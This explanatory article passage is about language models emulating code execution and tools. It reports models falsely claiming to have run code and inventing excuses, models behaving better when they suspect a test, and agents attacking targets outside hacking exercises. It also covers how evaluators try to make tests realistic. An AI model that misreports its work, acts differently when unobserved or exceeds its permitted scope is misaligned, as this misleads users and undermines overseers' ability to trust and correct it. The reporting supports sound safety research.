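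People who know how the generator works need far fewer outputs. Tao and Barkeshli describe an earlier attack on NumPy's generator that recovers the hidden number from 64 outputs, given the values of a and m and the scrambling method, though it can take 20,000 hours of processor time. The transformers had to discover the scrambling from examples and handle unseen values of a, which that attack can't do. But the researchers can't fully explain how the models make their predictions, so it isn't clear whether the models recovered the hidden number or found another pattern like the repeating digits.

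Python's `random` module uses a different generator, the Mersenne Twister. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (Li and Zeng, 2025) proves that a transformer can simulate it by writing out intermediate steps. Like the earlier proofs about written steps, this one doesn't show that training on the generator's output would produce such a transformer.

### Different rules for the same sequence

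Sometimes two rules give the same numbers, and a model learns the one that is easier for it. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences in which each number depends on the previous few. In one sequence, each number is the sum of the last three, as in 1, 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24. The researchers kept only the remainder after division by 127. From the fifth number on, doubling the last number and subtracting the one four places before the new one gives the same result. For example, 24 is 2 × 13 − 2.

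Models readily learned the second rule, which combines two earlier numbers instead of three. The second rule needs four earlier numbers, so it can't predict the fourth number, and the models struggled there. This failure would barely lower accuracy averaged over a long sequence. When the second rule became usable only much later in the sequence, the models tended to learn the original rule directly.

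The researchers also changed which rule the models learned by weighting errors on the fourth number 40 times as heavily. The models then learned the original rule, though they took longer to get the later numbers right. The generator was the same in both cases, so the output alone didn't determine which procedure the models learned.

Chen and colleagues also compared inferring a rule with applying one named in the text. When a label before each number identified the rule, a two-layer model learned to apply ten rules. When it had to infer the rule from the sequence, it learned only two, and no model they tested learned four when all the rules were mixed from the start. The two-layer model did learn four when the researchers introduced them gradually, so it had enough capacity for all four, and the order of the training data determined whether it learned them.

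## When emulated output stands in for a real run

Readers can't tell from printed output alone whether a computer or a language model produced it. Degrave had asked for an imaginary terminal, so he wasn't misled. But people who ask a model for a real result can get an emulated one without knowing it.

### Models that claim to have run code

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model had no tool for running code but often claimed to have run some. In one conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, a user asked for a random 512-bit prime number, which has about 154 digits. The model gave a number and described tests that had supposedly confirmed it was prime. The number wasn't prime, and when the user challenged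 it, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake. A real interpreter can find such a prime almost instantly, but only about one in 177 odd numbers of that size is prime, so a plausible guess will nearly always be wrong.

Transluce proposed several causes. Training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't penalise a false account of how the model reached them, and can favour guessing over admitting failure. A model trained with a code tool may keep describing its use after developers remove the tool. OpenAI's software removes the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so when a user asks where a number came from, the model may have no record and make up a plausible explanation.

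Web text is another likely cause. On programming forums, people who write "I ran this and got 33" have usually run the code. A model continuing such a discussion may predict that sentence as readily as the number, and so emulate the person as well as the program.

Some of these claims are hard to classify as true or false. In an example from Halstead and Westover, o3-mini was asked for the result of some code and told to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They present the reply as a model claiming to have done work it could not do, and suspect that OpenAI's safety training is the cause. But a model can carry out short programs in its written reasoning, so "I executed the code" is roughly true if the model wrote out every step, and false if it guessed the result or used a shortcut.

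OpenAI later trained its models to admit when they couldn't do a task. It gave GPT-5 impossible tasks, disabled its tools or made them return errors, and rewarded it for saying so. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often the responses were deceptive in tests of this kind:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
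| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The tests closely resemble the training, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. In conversations typical of ordinary use, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. These figures cover every kind of deception, including minor ones, so false claims of having run code were probably rarer.

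OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further drop. In coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports of actions, tool use or checks, GPT-6 Astra misrepresented its work a quarter as often as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Astra failed to say so a tenth as often as Sol. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions it normally adds to discourage such behaviour, so the results don't measure how often users encounter it.

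A user who needs to know whether code ran can check the log of real tool calls kept by the software around the model. Without a log, the user can ask the model for the SHA-256 hash of a new string and check it on another machine. A wrong hash shows that the model didn't report the result of a correct run.

### Emulated tools in safety tests

Safety researchers want to know what an AI agent would do with access to email, bank accounts or servers. Testing on real accounts would be risky, and building realistic copies takes a lot of work. In ToolEmu, a testing system from 2023, a language model instead reads each request the agent makes to a tool and writes what the tool would have returned.

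Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates more of the test. According to Anthropic, an "auditor" model talks to the model under test, invents the tools, and writes their results. A third model scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A small error in an emulated tool's output, such as a file size that is off by one, can show the model that the environment is fake, even if the error doesn't matter to the test itself. The model may then behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) lists inconsistent tool responses among the clues that testers can usually avoid. It added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions for realism and sends unrealistic ones back to be rewritten. Anthropic also rewrote the test scenarios. Together, the changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how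 often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. They also made some tests less effective, because the opportunities to misbehave became so subtle that some models missed them.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested misses any suspicion it doesn't write down. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured realism by showing a judge model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asking which was the test. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would mistake the test for the real transcript 50% of the time. It made this mistake 4.6% of the time for Petri's coding tests, and 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases instead of inventing its own.

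The more realistic tests didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated, which could mean that suspicion hadn't affected its behaviour or that the new tests were still too easy to recognise. Better tools also weren't enough when the scenario itself was implausible. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the judge almost never mistook the test for real use, even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised that rate to 15.0%, and combining the rewrite with the real materials raised it to 19.3%.

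OpenAI made its emulation more realistic by replacing only the end of real conversations. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra continue from there. A language model emulated the tools, but it could run code in a reconstructed copy of the files to inform its replies. A judge picked Astra's version as the real one 42.6% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the 32.8% for Petri, because most of each conversation in OpenAI's test was real.

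Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, against 0.76% in the original conversations. This didn't seem to explain OpenAI's main result, that Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Among tasks where neither model mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. But suspicions that the models never wrote down could still have affected the result.

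A model's suspicion that its environment is simulated is a bigger problem in another test that OpenAI reports. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which other language models emulated every tool. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. With an explicit ban, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the emulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, these results would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network.

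Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real things as simulated. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* discusses two incidents in which Claude agents attacked real targets on the internet during hacking tests. The agents sometimes seemed to think that parts of their environment, including the people they were attacking, were simulated. A model can have good reason to suspect a simulation and still be wrong, so testers can't assume an agent is safe because it behaves badly only in apparent simulations.

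### Training agents in emulated environments

Developers can also use emulated environments to train agents through reinforcement learning. The Qwen team did this with Qwen-AgentWorld in place of the real tools, then tested the agents on real software. Any gains therefore had to carry over from the emulation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports these scores on two tests of multi-step tool use:

| Training in emulated environments | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
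|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Without control instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| With control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

The control instructions specified how the emulator should respond at each turn, including which errors to produce, which results to withhold and what final state counted as success. The team thinks training without them failed because the emulator had too little information about the environment to respond faithfully, and says the bottleneck is a sufficiently detailed initial state. This is plausible, since an emulator can't return the right customer record if it hasn't been given the database's contents. But the instructions also made the tasks harder in useful ways, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the added information.

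The quality of the emulator matters too. In another experiment, the team expanded a few recorded sessions into 4,000 emulated environments for everyday computer work, such as scheduling and sorting email. Training in them raised an agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model, emulated them instead, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8.

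For emulated web search, the team built 1,000 fictional settings, each with a database of invented facts, so that agents had to search instead of recalling answers. The fictional settings also kept agents from mistaking invented results for facts about the real world. An agent trained this way raised its score on a real search test from 34.0 to 50.3. One trained with a live search engine reached 45.6, though the comparison covers only the first 60 training steps.

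The two agents also learned different habits. The emulated search results left out full answers by design, so the first agent learned to open more pages, from an average of 2.5 per task to 4.0. Real search results often contained enough information, so the second agent learned to open fewer, and its average fell to 1.5. An agent can learn an emulator's mistakes in the same way. In the text game described earlier, a model accepted a command that the real game rejects, and training on its replies would have taught an agent to keep using that command.

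### Predicting experiments before running them

Emulation can save the most time when a real run is slow. An agent that develops machine-learning programs may have to train a model for hours to test an idea. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 such programs and their recorded results. The model takes a program, a summary of the data, the installed packages and the time limit, then predicts the terminal output, including any error and the program's final score.

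The model was tested on 1,700 new programs for the same 17 tasks it was trained on. A judging model decided whether the predicted terminal output matched the real output, so a match didn't have to be exact. A predicted score counted as correct if it was within 5% of the real one.

| Method | Terminal output | Type of error, if any | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-World | 77.9% | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, not trained for this | 41.1% | 57.2% | 18.6% |
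| Copying the result of the most similar training program | 28.0% | 41.1% | 55.6% |

Copying a similar program's result gave the right score more than half the time. Much of MLE-World's accuracy on scores could therefore come from knowing what is typical for each task. Copying worked much worse for terminal output, because changing one line can cause a different error. MLE-World did much better than copying on terminal output, so it must have learned more than typical results. On three tasks left out of its training, it matched 53.3% of outputs, compared with 42.1% for DeepSeek with reasoning.

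MLE-World predicted every syntax error, since these are visible in the code. It did worst on programs that ran out of time, because the text doesn't directly show how long a program will take on a particular machine.

The researchers then gave these predictions to an agent searching for good solutions. The agent compared several programs by their predicted results before choosing one. The system decided whether to run the chosen program based on the probability MLE-World assigned to its first output token, which names the type of error or indicates a clean run. MLE-World's predictions were more accurate when this probability was high, so the system ran the program when it was low and usually relied on the prediction otherwise. It skipped any program it expected to time out, but always ran one whose predicted score was the best so far.

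Without MLE-World, the agent reached an average leaderboard percentile of 45.4 and spent 9.9 hours of each 12-hour trial running programs. Five versions that used predictions and ran only some programs averaged between 48.3 and 55.4 and spent 4.8 to 6.2 hours running them. Each version had only three trials per task, so some of these gains could be due to chance. Wrong predictions could waste the agent's time, but they couldn't inflate its results, because the system used real scores to choose the final submission.

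### When to use a real interpreter

How accurate an emulator needs to be depends on what its output is for. If the output is used to train an agent, a few random errors may do little harm, but the agent will learn a false rule from an error that recurs in the same situation. In a safety test, the output has to be convincing and consistent, and its errors must not change what the tested model does. If someone will rely on the output as fact, it has to be correct.

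Even a very accurate emulator can fall short of that last standard. The best models predict about 99% of outputs correctly on CRUXEval's short functions. If errors were independent, a report with 100 such outputs would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a wrong output would probably look as plausible as the others.

For most code, there is also little to gain from emulation. A short Python function usually runs in a fraction of a second, while CWM needed hundreds of tokens to trace one and still made mistakes. For slower programs, a simple rule is to run the code when

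```
(chance the prediction is wrong) × (cost of a wrong answer) > (cost of running the code)
```

If a prediction has a 5% chance of being wrong and a mistake would waste an hour, relying on it wastes three minutes on average, so a real run that takes one minute is worthwhile. This calculation requires a reasonable estimate of the chance of error, which a model's stated confidence may not provide.

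Some outputs, such as the contents of an unseen file or the current price of a product, need a real machine however good the emulator is. Untrusted or destructive code can run on an isolated machine that its owner can reset.

When the real environment isn't available but its rules are known exactly, a model can write a program that simulates it. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of language models used as simulators, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that such a program gives more reproducible results and enforces the rules more strictly than a model that predicts each reply. The model could still make a mistake in the simulator, but people can read and test the code and correct the mistake once instead of checking every output.
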